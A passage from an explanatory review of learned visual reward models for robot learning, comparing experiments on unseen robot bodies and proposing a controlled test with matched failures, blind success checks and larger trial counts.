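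RoboReward's training data included 3,826 examples from WidowX robots, so the WidowX was not a new body for it. The starting policy had also learned from WidowX recordings.

### Where policies have met a new body

Simulated control environments measure policy success independently of the learned reward, but they vary in how much the body changes between reward training and policy learning. X-MAGICAL holds out each of its four simple agents in turn. In Franka Kitchen, VIP used an encoder trained only on human video, but the goal image showed the simulated arm. Most of the Meta-World experiments trained the reward on the same simulated Sawyer that later practised the tasks. The Video-Language Critic experiment with Open X-Embodiment was an exception, although real Sawyers made up a small part of its training data.

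Real robots provide a more demanding test, but researchers seldom combine an unseen body with practice on the hardware:

| Reward | Real robot | In the reward's training data | How the policy learned from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion Prediction Reward | Franka | No | Trial and error on the robot |
| HuDOR | Four-fingered hand | No | Trial and error on the robot |
| VIP, original experiment | Franka | No | Weighted copying of recordings |
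| PROGRESSOR | UR5 | No | Weighted copying of recordings |
| Robometer | SO-101 | No | Offline RL on recordings |
| GraphIRL | xArm | No | Trial and error in simulation |
| X-Sim | Franka | No | Trial and error in simulation |
| Robometer | Franka | Yes | Trial and error on the robot |
| RoboReward-8B | WidowX | Yes | Trial and error on the robot |
| Rank2Reward | xArm | Yes | Trial and error on the robot |

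Seven of these ten experiments used a body absent from the reward's training data, but only two of the seven had a real robot practise with the reward. The rewards in those two experiments follow the motion of an object instead of scoring the whole image. The broad language-conditioned models have good rankings and offline results on unseen robots, but their main online results come from familiar robots.

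### A stronger test

To isolate the effect of the robot's body, researchers could train two reward models on the same videos, adding videos of the test robot to only one model's data. The other model's data would also have to exclude nearly identical arms. A large model's pretraining data might still include the test robot, so researchers could fit it with a newly made gripper. The tasks, cameras and scenes would stay the same as for a familiar robot.

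The recorded part of the test would include failures that match the successes in length and end with the arm in a similar pose. Length matters because RL attempts often stop at success. If every success lasts 20 steps and every failure runs to the 100-step limit, a scorer that gives shorter videos higher scores ranks every success above every failure. The baselines should therefore include a frame counter and a score that uses only the arm's position.

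The robot would then practise on hardware using only the learned reward. Other policies would start from the same point and train with human judgement, a sparse success reward or the frame counter. A sensor on the drawer, or people who did not know which reward had trained each policy, would check whether the final attempts succeeded. Checking them with the learned reward would count its mistakes as successes.

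The test would need several unseen robots because the results from one arm may reflect its particular gripper or size. It would also need more than the usual 20 trials per policy, since success rates of 50% and 70% could easily differ by chance with so few. With 100 trials, the same gap would be nearly three times its standard error.
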